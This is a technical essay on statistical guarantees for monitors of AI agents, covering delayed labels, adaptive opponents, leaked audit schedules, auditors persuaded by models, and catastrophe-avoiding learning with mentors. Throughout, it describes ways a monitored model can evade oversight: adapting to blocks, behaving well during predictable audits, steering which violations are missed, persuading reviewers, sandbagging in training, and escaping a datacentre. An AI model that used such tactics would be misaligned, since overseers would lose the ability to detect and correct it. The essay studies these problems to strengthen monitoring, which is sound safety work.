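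One solution is to run 500 copies of the method in turn. The first handles outputs 1, 501, 1,001 and so on, the second handles outputs 2, 502, 1,002 and so on, and each copy receives the label for its previous output before its next decision. El Halabi and Brandt show that the delayed adaptive rule they study splits into separate sequences like these, so its long-run bound grows roughly in proportion to the delay. With a step of 0.05, each copy of the threshold rule may miss 21 more bad outputs than it should. Across 500 copies, that comes to 10,500, more than the total number of outputs.

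A single threshold that applies each correction when its label arrives does far better. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) shows for a related rule that the delay then multiplies only the amount by which the level can overshoot its range. For the threshold rule, the same argument limits the misses above the target to

$$\frac{B}{\eta}+D\,(1-\alpha)$$

where $D$ is the largest number of bad outputs among any 500 consecutive outputs. If the bad outputs are evenly spread, $D$ is 10 and the bound rises only from 21 to 29. The drawback is that corrections for up to ten misses can arrive after the threshold is already low enough, and the monitor then flags too much for a while.

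Delay weakens regret bounds more. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* also handles delay by running copies of the algorithm in turn. If the owner does this with exponential weights, a delay of ten rounds raises the bound from 107 to 339. Nine changes at known times give the same bound, because both cases involve ten separate runs of 1,000 rounds that share no information. With a delay of 500 rounds, the bound is about 2,400.

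Liu's cap also still holds under delay if each copy applies it separately. But at a 10% target, each copy must catch nine bad outputs before its first permitted miss. If 200 bad outputs are spread evenly over 500 copies, no copy reaches nine catches, so the monitor flags all 10,000 outputs.

Some labels never arrive. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that can track only a limited number of pending predictions and must choose which to follow and for how long.

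A late label may also be out of date. If developers update an agent every day, a label that takes a week describes a version no longer in use. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the memory of the process, meaning the time over which past errors remain informative about new ones. In one of their simulations, each forecast error partly repeats the previous one. A correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring errors falls to 0.60 across ten steps, while a correlation of 0.6 falls below 0.01. The ratio of delay to memory predicted the quality of the prediction intervals well in these simulations, but less well when only the size of the errors persisted or when the process switched between distinct states.

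## What remains when the monitored system reacts to the monitor?

A monitor can itself cause changes, whereas those in the previous section would mostly have happened anyway. Users reword blocked requests, and an agent may adjust its behaviour to the monitoring decisions it has observed. Developers report that newer models are becoming harder to monitor, which makes such reactions a practical concern.

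Most of the proofs for arbitrary sequences still apply when the monitored system reacts to the monitor. The error bound of the threshold rule, the calibration bounds and the regret bound of exponential weights hold even if each output depends on every past decision. Error rates and calibration errors keep their meaning, because they describe only the outputs that occurred. Regret is harder to interpret, because it evaluates the comparison rule on those same outputs, although using that rule might have led to different ones.

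### Regret when another rule would have changed the outputs

Suppose the owner runs a lenient threshold, which misses 40 of the 200 bad outputs and raises 300 false alarms. If each miss adds 20 to the loss and each false alarm adds 1, the total loss is 1,100. On the same outputs, a strict threshold would have missed 20 and raised 800 false alarms, for a loss of 1,200. The lenient threshold therefore has no regret relative to the strict one. But suppose the agent gives up a forbidden task after a few blocks, so that only 20 bad outputs would have occurred under the strict threshold. With the same error rates, the strict threshold's loss would have been about 855.

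Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that ordinary regret describes an impossible situation here, because it compares the method with another rule as if the opponent would still react to the method's actual choices. A method can even achieve low regret by making the alternatives look bad. If one choice always leads the opponent to give every option the same high loss, a method that repeats this choice has almost no regret, although its total loss grows in every round.

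They propose policy regret instead, which compares the method's loss with the loss another rule would have had if it had been running from the start. Let $a_t$ be the monitor that the method follows in round $t$, and let the loss $f_t$ depend on all choices up to that round. Policy regret is

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right]-\min_b\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(b,\dots,b)$$

where $b$ is a single monitor used throughout. In the example it is 1,100 − 855 = 245. If past choices don't affect the losses, policy regret equals ordinary regret.

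Keeping ordinary regret low can also lead to worse results. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. If both keep their ordinary regret low, their average play converges to mutual defection, where each earns 0.2 per round. If both start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move, each earns 0.6. Yet their ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because it counts what each player would have gained by defecting if the other had kept cooperating.

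### Opponents with long and short memories

No method can keep policy regret low against every opponent. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, the opponent identifies in advance the monitor that the method is most likely to choose first. If the method chooses it, every later round has a loss of 1, whatever the method does. Otherwise, every round has a loss of 0. With ten monitors, at least one has a 10% or greater chance of being chosen first, so the method's expected loss over 10,000 rounds is at least about 1,000. Using any of the other nine monitors throughout would have produced no loss. The method's ordinary regret is zero, because all ten monitors have the same loss within each round.

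A guarantee is possible if the opponent reacts only to the last $m$ choices. The method then keeps the same monitor for a batch of $\tau$ rounds and treats the batch as a single round with the average loss. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the opponent behaves as if that monitor had been running all along. If $R(J)$ is the underlying method's ordinary regret bound for $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

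$$\tau\,R\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

Longer batches reduce the middle term but leave fewer batches to learn from.

In this setting, labels show how the other nine monitors would have judged the outputs that occurred, but not which outputs would have occurred under those monitors. The owner therefore needs a bandit method, which learns only from the monitor that ran. Arora and colleagues use EXP3. With ten monitors, 10,000 rounds and $m=1$, the best batch length is 6 rounds and the bound is about 4,780 mistakes, compared with about 5,000 from tossing a coin. Reducing the bound to 0.01 per round takes about a billion rounds.

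Real opponents may also violate the memory condition. An agent that sees only the last few decisions might satisfy it, but if developers train the agent on the monitor's past decisions, even very old ones can influence its behaviour. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, consider environments whose state also changes during play. They show that efficient learning is impossible if the opponent has unlimited memory or changes how it reacts over time. Even without these problems, learning remains hard if the method must choose from a very large number of strategies. Their algorithms reach a policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ if the opponent also responds similarly to similar strategies.

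Liu and colleagues find that a short memory isn't enough if the benchmark includes rules that react to past events. A player can record an old event in its latest move, so even a memory of one round can carry information forward indefinitely. They instead require the influence of the past to fade exponentially. For example, if two histories agree in the last ten rounds, their earlier differences might change the probability of an action by at most 0.05%. If the opponent and the benchmark both meet this condition, and the benchmark changes slowly, regret per round can go to zero. But the general method requires solving an optimisation problem that may be intractable.

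### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a monitor predicts that an agent's task will go wrong, a person may step in, and the task then goes well. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 that a correct forecast exists if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.

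*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to find such forecasts efficiently without the continuity condition. Defensive forecasting works even if Reality chooses the label after seeing the forecast, so it also works if the forecast causes the label. To get a fixed predictor, Perdomo runs the online method for many rounds, then picks one of the forecasting rules from those rounds at random for each new case.

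The resulting forecasts can be calibrated but useless. In Perdomo's example, the probability of a bad outcome is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a slightly higher number is almost perfectly calibrated under every continuous test, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Always forecasting 0% would make the bad outcome happen only 1% of the time, with an average squared error of 0.01.

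The calibrated forecaster in this example still does at least as well as any alternative on the data that its own forecasts produced. Its weakness appears only when each alternative is judged on the data that the alternative would have produced. This is the difference between ordinary regret and policy regret. Accuracy is also an incomplete goal for a monitor that influences outcomes. Always forecasting 100% has the same squared error of 0.01, but it leads to bad outcomes 99% of the time.

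*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes a separate forecast for each possible response. Suppose officials introduce social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be right, but it is right to forecast many cases without distancing and few with it. A monitor could likewise forecast what will happen if a person intervenes and if nobody does. The owner can check only one of the two forecasts each time, so they would have to vary the response to learn about both.

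### What has to stay secret

Many of the guarantees depend on hiding a random choice. In the following cases, the opponent may know the method and everything that happened in past rounds:

| Guarantee | The opponent may also know | Secret until the label is settled |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule with full labels | The current threshold | Nothing |
| Smooth calibration with deterministic forecasts | The current forecast | Nothing |
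| Sharp calibration | The odds of each forecast | The forecast drawn |
| Exponential weights | The current weights | The monitor drawn |
| Error rates with random audits | The audit rate and thresholds | Whether an audit will take place |

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) compares the random forecast to a mixed strategy in a game such as rock, paper, scissors. Knowing the odds of each move doesn't help the opponent unless they also know which move will be played.

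In their earlier work on smooth calibration, Foster and Hart call a forecast leaky if the opponent learns it before acting. Oakes and Dawid's counterexample shows that leaky forecasts cannot guarantee sharp calibration, but deterministic forecasts can guarantee smooth calibration even when they leak.

Whether smooth calibration is enough depends on how the owner uses the forecasts. With a sharp blocking threshold, like the 5% one in the earlier example, an opponent who sees the forecasts can get every bad output through. Foster and Hart (2022) recommend decisions that vary continuously with the forecast. Suppose the monitor blocks at random, with a probability that rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 4% to 1 at 6%. It then blocks every output with a forecast above 6%, so in the long run at most about 6% of the allowed outputs can be bad. The opponent may see the forecast but must not see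 the random draw that decides whether to block. This guarantee also takes many rounds to become useful. The blocking probability changes 50 times as fast as the forecast, so a smooth calibration error of 10 outputs can become an error of 500 in the number of bad outputs allowed.

Even a partial leak of the audit schedule makes random audits less useful. If the agent learns in advance when about half of the audits will happen and behaves well in those rounds, the audits reveal only about half as many misses as they would without the leak. Auditing every twentieth output takes as much work as auditing a random 5%, but anyone who notices the pattern can predict every audit.

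### Which errors the target permits

A target missed-detection rate doesn't determine which bad outputs the monitor misses, so an opponent may be able to choose them. With 200 bad outputs, a 5% target allows 10 misses. If 190 are rude replies and 10 are password leaks, a monitor could catch every rude reply, miss every leak and still meet the target. Minor violations also increase the number of misses allowed, since another 200 rude replies would permit 10 more.

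A separate 5% target for leaks doesn't solve the problem. With a step size of 0.05, the threshold rule can exceed its allowance by up to 21 misses, and there are only 10 leaks.

Weighting by severity works better if the weights are right. Suppose a missed leak counts as 100 and a missed rude reply as 1, and the threshold moves in proportion to these weights. The total severity is then 1,190, so a 5% target allows 59.5 of missed severity. By the same calculation as before, the rule can exceed this by at most 115, for a total of 174.5, which permits one missed leak but not two. The drawback is that a missed leak lowers the threshold by 4.75, which puts it far below the range of the scores, so the monitor flags everything for the rest of the run.

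This calculation requires a label and a correct weight for every bad output. But the harm from a leaked password depends on what it unlocks and who finds it, which an auditor may not know. If the auditor records a leak as a minor violation, the leak counts as 1 and the weighting does not protect against it.

### When the auditor can be persuaded

If a model can persuade the auditor that a bad output is acceptable, the error bounds apply to the auditor's verdicts but no longer to whether outputs are actually bad. Suppose the auditor wrongly accepts 30 of the 200 bad outputs and labels the other 170 bad. A monitor that exactly meets a 10% target for missed detections misses 17 of those 170. If it also allows the 30 that the auditor accepted, it misses 47 of the 200, a true missed-detection rate of 23.5%.

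Such errors also affect later decisions. If the monitor blocks one of the 30, the record shows a false alarm, and a rule with a false-alarm target becomes more likely to allow similar outputs. Errors caused by persuasion can do more damage than the same number of random labelling errors, because the model may use persuasion for the most harmful outputs.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite a study in which explanations from language models made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. In their own tests, they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult questions. The reviewer was a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could question Sonnet for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers. It accepted 18 when Sonnet was also told that the reviewer was a smaller model and asked to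 give a convincing defence, but the difference may be due to chance.

The reviewer, Haiku, did worse on harder questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, even though Sonnet had not been told to deceive. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without a revision but only 25% of the correct ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right.

### A review that holds against every strategy

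In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues proved a guarantee for a person who reviews a single claim by a model. The person doesn't have to judge how convincing the argument is. They carry out a series of checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim. Let $q$ be the highest probability with which a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and $c$ the lowest probability with which the reviewer executes a check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

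$$\bar q=1-c\,(1-q)$$

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$. The reviewer rejects the claim after any failed check and accepts it once the evidence reaches $1/\delta$. If the claim is false, the expected value of the evidence after each check is no higher than its value before, so by Ville's inequality the reviewer ever accepts the claim with probability at most $\delta$, however the model adapts its answers to the reviewer's questions.

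Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The reviewer lists every requirement the schedule must meet and checks one at random in each round. With 100 requirements, each check has at least a 1% chance of exposing a faulty schedule. If the reviewer carries out 90% of the checks correctly and $\delta$ is 5%, the schedule must pass 332 checks before the reviewer accepts it. The reviewer may also use some rounds to follow up suspicious answers, as long as each round has a fixed probability of being a random check. If that probability is one half, the number of rounds rises to about 665.

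Long reviews also make it harder to accept a true claim, because each check is another opportunity for a mistake. For the schedule, the guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim is practically zero. The method works better if each check is more powerful. For example, one random test for the product of two matrices exposes a wrong result at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such tests limit false acceptance to 3.3% and accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. The calculation assumes that the reviewer executes about 99% of the tests correctly and that the model gives usable answers 99% of the time.

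The theorem needs no assumption about the model's honesty, but it makes strong assumptions about the claim and the reviewer. The claim must be definitely true or false and stay fixed during the review. Suitable checks may not exist for some claims, including those about how a program behaves on every possible input. The bound on the reviewer's mistakes must hold after every possible exchange, not just on average, even if the model gives accurate answers in a form that makes them hard to check. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested whether people can be this reliable.

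The limit $\delta$ also applies to each claim separately. If an agent submits 20 false claims and each has a 5% chance of being accepted, on average one is accepted.

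## Do these guarantees cover harms that cannot be undone?

A risk that is tiny in each round can become large over many rounds. Suppose each of the agent's 10,000 outputs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of getting through all of them without one is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.37$$

although the average risk per output is only 0.01%. Most of the guarantees so far limit sums or averages, which is reasonable if good rounds can make up for bad ones. If a single disaster ends everything, what counts is the product of the chances of getting through each round.

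By this measure, an ordinary target rate can be far too lenient. Suppose each missed bad output has a 1% chance of causing irreparable damage. A 10% target allows 20 misses among the 200 bad outputs, which leaves an 82% chance of avoiding such damage. The threshold rule can exceed its target by 21 misses, for a total of 41, which lowers the chance to 66%. The monitor can miss only one bad output if the chance is to stay at 99%.

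Ordinary regret bounds allow total regret to grow like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, as long as the average shrinks. If every extra mistake has the same small chance of being fatal, a method can satisfy such a bound while its chance of avoiding disaster falls towards zero as the run gets longer.

### Low stakes and high stakes

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed treating recoverable and unrecoverable errors as separate problems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses his definition of a low-stakes setting as one where a few decisions can do only a little damage. In that setting, new kinds of input may cause a series of bad decisions, but developers can correct the errors by further training before the damage becomes serious. In a high-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can do unacceptable damage before developers can correct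 the system.

The formal definition uses two numbers. The most that a single decision can change the total utility is $\rho$, and $k$ is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, so $\rho k$ is roughly the damage possible in the meantime. With a perfect training objective, the system's total utility could stay within order

$$\rho k\sqrt T$$

of that of an aligned system, meaning one that does what its developers intend. Proofs of such bounds for gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, require a convex loss function. Neural networks don't have one, so for them the bound is an assumption.

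In the running example, missing a bad output has a loss of 20. If retraining took effect after every output, the bound would be 2,000 over 10,000 outputs, ignoring constants. With a delay of 500 outputs, it would be 1,000,000, five times the loss from missing a bad output in every round. The bound is informative only if $T$ exceeds $k^2$, which is 250,000 outputs here. If one decision can destroy everything of value, $\rho$ is so large that the bound never rules out total loss.

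Even when each decision has low stakes, many small changes can add up to great harm if people don't understand what the system is doing.

### A safety case built on online training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and her co-authors, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketch one for an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking data. The agent works on a question in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre.

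The developers train the agent through debate. In Buhl and colleagues' version, one copy of the model breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another copy estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model that simulates human judges decides the outcome, and the rewards should make honesty the best strategy for both copies. During deployment, every action goes through the same process, and the developers retrain the model every $k$ steps. The final paper must also pass several separate debates before anyone uses it.

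The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies.
2. Debaters who play this way are wrong in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$, during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

With an imperfect training objective, the bound on lost utility becomes

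$$\rho k\sqrt T+\rho\,\varepsilon'\,T$$

up to constants. The first term covers the time the system needs to adapt to new conditions, and the second covers errors that debate doesn't catch. With $k=10$ and $\varepsilon'=0.5\%$, the two terms are $1{,}000\rho$ and $50\rho$ after 10,000 actions. After 100 million, they are $100{,}000\rho$ and $500{,}000\rho$. Online training therefore can't bring the average loss bound below $\rho\varepsilon'$, however long it continues.

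The last claim has to address these remaining errors. Buhl and colleagues assume pessimistically that every error is as harmful as possible, then argue that sabotage would take at least $Z$ bad actions in one run. If a run has 2,000 actions and $\varepsilon=0.5\%$, the agent makes about ten errors, so $Z$ has to be well above ten. The calculation is valid only if the error rate holds within each run, not just on average over many runs.

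The sketch also depends on these conditions:

- The models must not avoid highly rewarded strategies during training to prevent developers from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to guarantee this yet.
- A debater must not be able to win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find.
- Small changes in the estimated probabilities must not change the result of a debate. If they do, the protocol they have in mind gives no answer, which makes it less useful but not unsafe.
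- Human judges, and the models that simulate them, must not make large systematic errors.
- The agent must not escape from the datacentre, interfere with the reset or coordinate with other runs. After the break-in at Hugging Face, developers can't take isolation for granted.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. It fails in high-stakes settings because one bad action may do the damage before retraining can prevent another. They suggest checking many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but expect this to fix only part of the argument. They still see a use for the low-stakes version, since carefully restricted early systems might help with the research needed to make later ones safe.

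### Asking a mentor before acting

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study the high-stakes case in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In each round, the agent receives an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows the agent what the mentor would do. In the running example, the mentor would be an auditor who decides whether to allow or block an output before it takes effect.

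The payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, provided that none has happened before. Because of this condition, the product of the payoffs is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, even if the rounds are not independent. With $\mu_t^m$ for the payoff of the mentor's action, regret is

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^m-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

The goal is for both this difference and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to go to zero as $T$ grows. The agent never observes the payoffs, because it sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

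To act without asking, the agent has to transfer knowledge between similar situations. Plaut and her co-authors call the necessary assumption local generalisation. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, then for some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\bigr|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

So if the mentor allowed one output, allowing a very similar one is almost as safe as following the mentor's advice on it.

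### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of inputs on which the agent asks the mentor goes to zero, the worst-case expected regret goes to 1. The agent can then be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid. This holds even if the inputs are independent draws and the agent knows $L$ and all the inputs in advance.

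The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one action is safe throughout, and the other is safe at the edges but slightly dangerous in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the one that is safe throughout can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. A question about one section therefore gives no information about the others.

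Suppose $L=1$, there are 1,000 sections, and the agent asks 100 questions in 10,000 rounds. At least 900 sections never get a question. The agent has to guess in those sections and is wrong in about 4,500 rounds. Each wrong action is fatal with an average probability of 1 in 4,000, but together they reduce the chance of survival to 32%. With a million rounds, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections, the chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

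The number of sections must be chosen carefully, because narrower sections also make each mistake less dangerous. With one section per round, even an agent that was always wrong would have at least about a 61% chance of surviving.

### When occasional questions are enough

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. This condition has two versions.

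In one version, the policy class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is always right. In this version, the adversary may choose the inputs freely.

The other version requires the policies to have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every combination of two actions. In return, the adversary may choose only the distribution of each input and may not give any region much more than its share of the probability.

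Rules that block outputs above a threshold suspicion score satisfy only the VC condition. As a class, they have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can always pick a new score between the highest one known to be allowed and the lowest one known to be blocked.

The algorithm limits the number of mistakes by running exponential weights on a finite set of policies that approximates the class. It queries the mentor in randomly chosen rounds and learns from the answers. To limit the danger of each mistake, it also queries the mentor whenever an input is unfamiliar, meaning that the input is not close enough to any stored input for which the mentor chose the proposed action.

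For inputs described by $n$ numbers, the rates are as follows, without constants and logarithmic factors:

| | Rate | $n=1$, 10,000 rounds | $n=1$, a million rounds | $n=10$, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | $T^{1/(2n+1)}$ | 22 | 100 | 1.6 |
| Risk per mistake | $T^{-2/(2n+1)}$ | 0.0022 | 0.0001 | 0.42 |
| Total added risk | $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ | 0.046 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Questions | $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ | 2,154 | 100,000 | 8,031 |

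The sum of the risks bounds the regret, because the difference between two products of numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than the sum of the differences between their factors. Longer runs allow more mistakes, but the algorithm is given the length in advance and uses a stricter test of familiarity for longer runs. The risk per mistake therefore falls faster than the number of mistakes rises, and the total risk goes to zero as runs get longer. The same bound holds for ordinary regret.

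The rates get much worse as more numbers are used to describe each output. At 10 dollars per question, the owner would pay about 21,500 dollars with one number per output and 80,000 with ten, compared with 100,000 for auditing everything. With ten numbers, reducing the total added risk to 1% would take $10^{42}$ rounds.

### What the mentor theorem assumes

Apart from the learnable policy class, the theorem requires that:

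- the mentor follows one fixed policy and answers whenever the agent asks, before the action takes effect
- the possible actions are finite in number, and the algorithm knows the number of rounds
- some numerical description of the inputs satisfies local generalisation, and the algorithm can measure distances in it, although it doesn't need to know $L$.

Inputs may otherwise depend on everything that happened before, and the payoffs may change from round to round.

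Local generalisation is probably the hardest of these conditions to justify for AI agents. A command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by a single character from one that deletes an entire disk. The description has to place them far apart, and an attacker will look for harmful outputs that it places close to harmless ones. But some such assumption is necessary, because if every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid all mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible to guarantee, even under the VC condition.

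Even with zero regret, the agent is only as safe as its mentor.

### Environments with no way back

So far, the comparison has given the agent and the mentor the same inputs. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let the agent's actions determine which situations it meets next, and some situations may be impossible to leave. In their "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing indicates which is which, so an agent without help or prior knowledge can only guess.

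Here, regret, like policy regret, compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Under ordinary regret, an agent stuck in "Hell" would count as a success, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

The proof starts from any ordinary online learning method with feedback in every round and proceeds in three steps:

1. It turns this method into one that learns only from the rounds where it asks.
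2. It adds questions about unfamiliar situations, which produces a method that avoids catastrophe.
3. It shows that any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without changing the algorithm.

Under local generalisation and the usual learnability conditions, both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of rounds. According to the paper, the two earlier results of this kind, both from 2019, covered only environments with finitely many states, where an agent could eventually ask about every state. One of them, by Kosoy, has the advantage that its agent can outperform a mentor who always acts safely and sometimes acts optimally.

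The regret bound grows as the number of rounds raised to the power $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$. With one number per situation ($n = 1$) and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 1,000 units of reward, ignoring constants. If each round earns between 0 and 1, a disaster in the last 1,000 rounds would reduce the total reward by at most that amount, so the bound doesn't by itself exclude a late disaster. The product of payoffs, by contrast, falls as much from a disaster in the last round as from the same disaster in the first.

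### Abstaining when no mentor is available

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. Abstaining has a reward of 0, while acting has a reward of at most 1 but can cause unlimited losses. The paper assumes that the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, and that acting is beneficial at the origin, which represents the most familiar situation. It also assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, which is a much stronger assumption than the mentor theorem needs.

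Caution is necessary when the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, because an algorithm that always acts in the first round can then have infinite expected regret. Many standard bandit methods start this way, since they try every option at least once. But even caution fails if all the inputs are very far away, at distance $T$. No algorithm can then guarantee that its average regret goes to zero, because a single action might lose about $LT$, while never acting might forgo a reward of 1 in every round.

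The algorithm of Liaw and Plaut abstains outside a trusted region with radius $\ln T$, which is 9.2 for 10,000 rounds. It divides the region into small cells and acts in each cell until the observed rewards show that acting there does harm. It therefore takes some harmful actions by design, but with $L=1$ the harm from each is at most about 9.

Its regret is at most of order

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,\Pr(\lVert x\rVert\ge\ln T)$$

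for fixed $L$ and noise. With one number per input and 10,000 rounds, the first term is 464 without the logarithmic factor and about 39,000 with it. Never acting has a regret of at most 10,000, so the bound promises nothing at this length.

The model also covers irreparable harm only in a limited sense. A loss of 10,000 ruins a run of 10,000 rounds, but a long enough run can make up for it. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this limitation and suggest studying situations that an agent can never leave.

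### Separate rounds for exploration

An older model of bandits with catastrophes separates learning from acting. In each round the learner selects an option, and a biased coin flip then determines whether the round is for exploration or deployment. The learner observes the option's reward and catastrophic risk but earns nothing in an exploration round, and earns the payoff but observes nothing in a deployment round. The payoff is the reward minus the ratio of the risk to a tolerance $\tau$, so if $\tau$ is one in a million, a one-in-a-million risk cancels out the highest possible reward.

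Regret and the number of exploration rounds are both of order $T^{5/6}$, however small the tolerance. Ignoring constants, that is about 2,154 for $T = 10{,}000$ rounds. The learner needs one option that never has catastrophic risk, and overestimates of how often to explore. The overestimates must be high enough to make the learner explore whenever the risk exceeds a limit, about 4.6 in a million in this example, but their total must not be too high. Much of the safety therefore comes from knowing beforehand where the danger might be.

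### What each approach needs from the supervisor

| Approach | Supervisor's task | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Online training through debate | Judge debates without large systematic errors | May follow the action |
| Asking for help | Give a safe answer in every unfamiliar case | Before the action |
| Abstaining | Define what is familiar; provide feedback on actions | Before the run; after each action |
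| Separate exploration | Measure small risks in a safe test environment | During exploration rounds |

Online training requires the least, because the judgements only have to be right on average, but it doesn't cover irreversible harm. Asking a mentor for help does, if the mentor is reliable enough. Suppose a mentor makes the wrong decision in 1 of 1,000 cases, and each wrong decision has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that copied this mentor perfectly would have about a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without a catastrophe. For a 99% chance, the mentor could be wrong in only about 1 of 10,000 cases. A mentor whom the agent can persuade, like the auditors in the previous section, is unlikely to be that reliable.

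An algorithm that abstains doesn't need an expert on call, but it has to find out how much harm its actions do. If an action leaks a password and no one notices for months, the algorithm will count that action as a success. Exploring in a separate test environment reveals risks without causing harm, provided that the environment is realistic and the agent can't distinguish it from deployment.

A monitor can sensibly combine abstaining with asking for help by holding back every unfamiliar output until a mentor decides what to do with it. This works for an email that can wait an hour, but may not work for an agent halfway through moving a database, because stopping there can destroy data.
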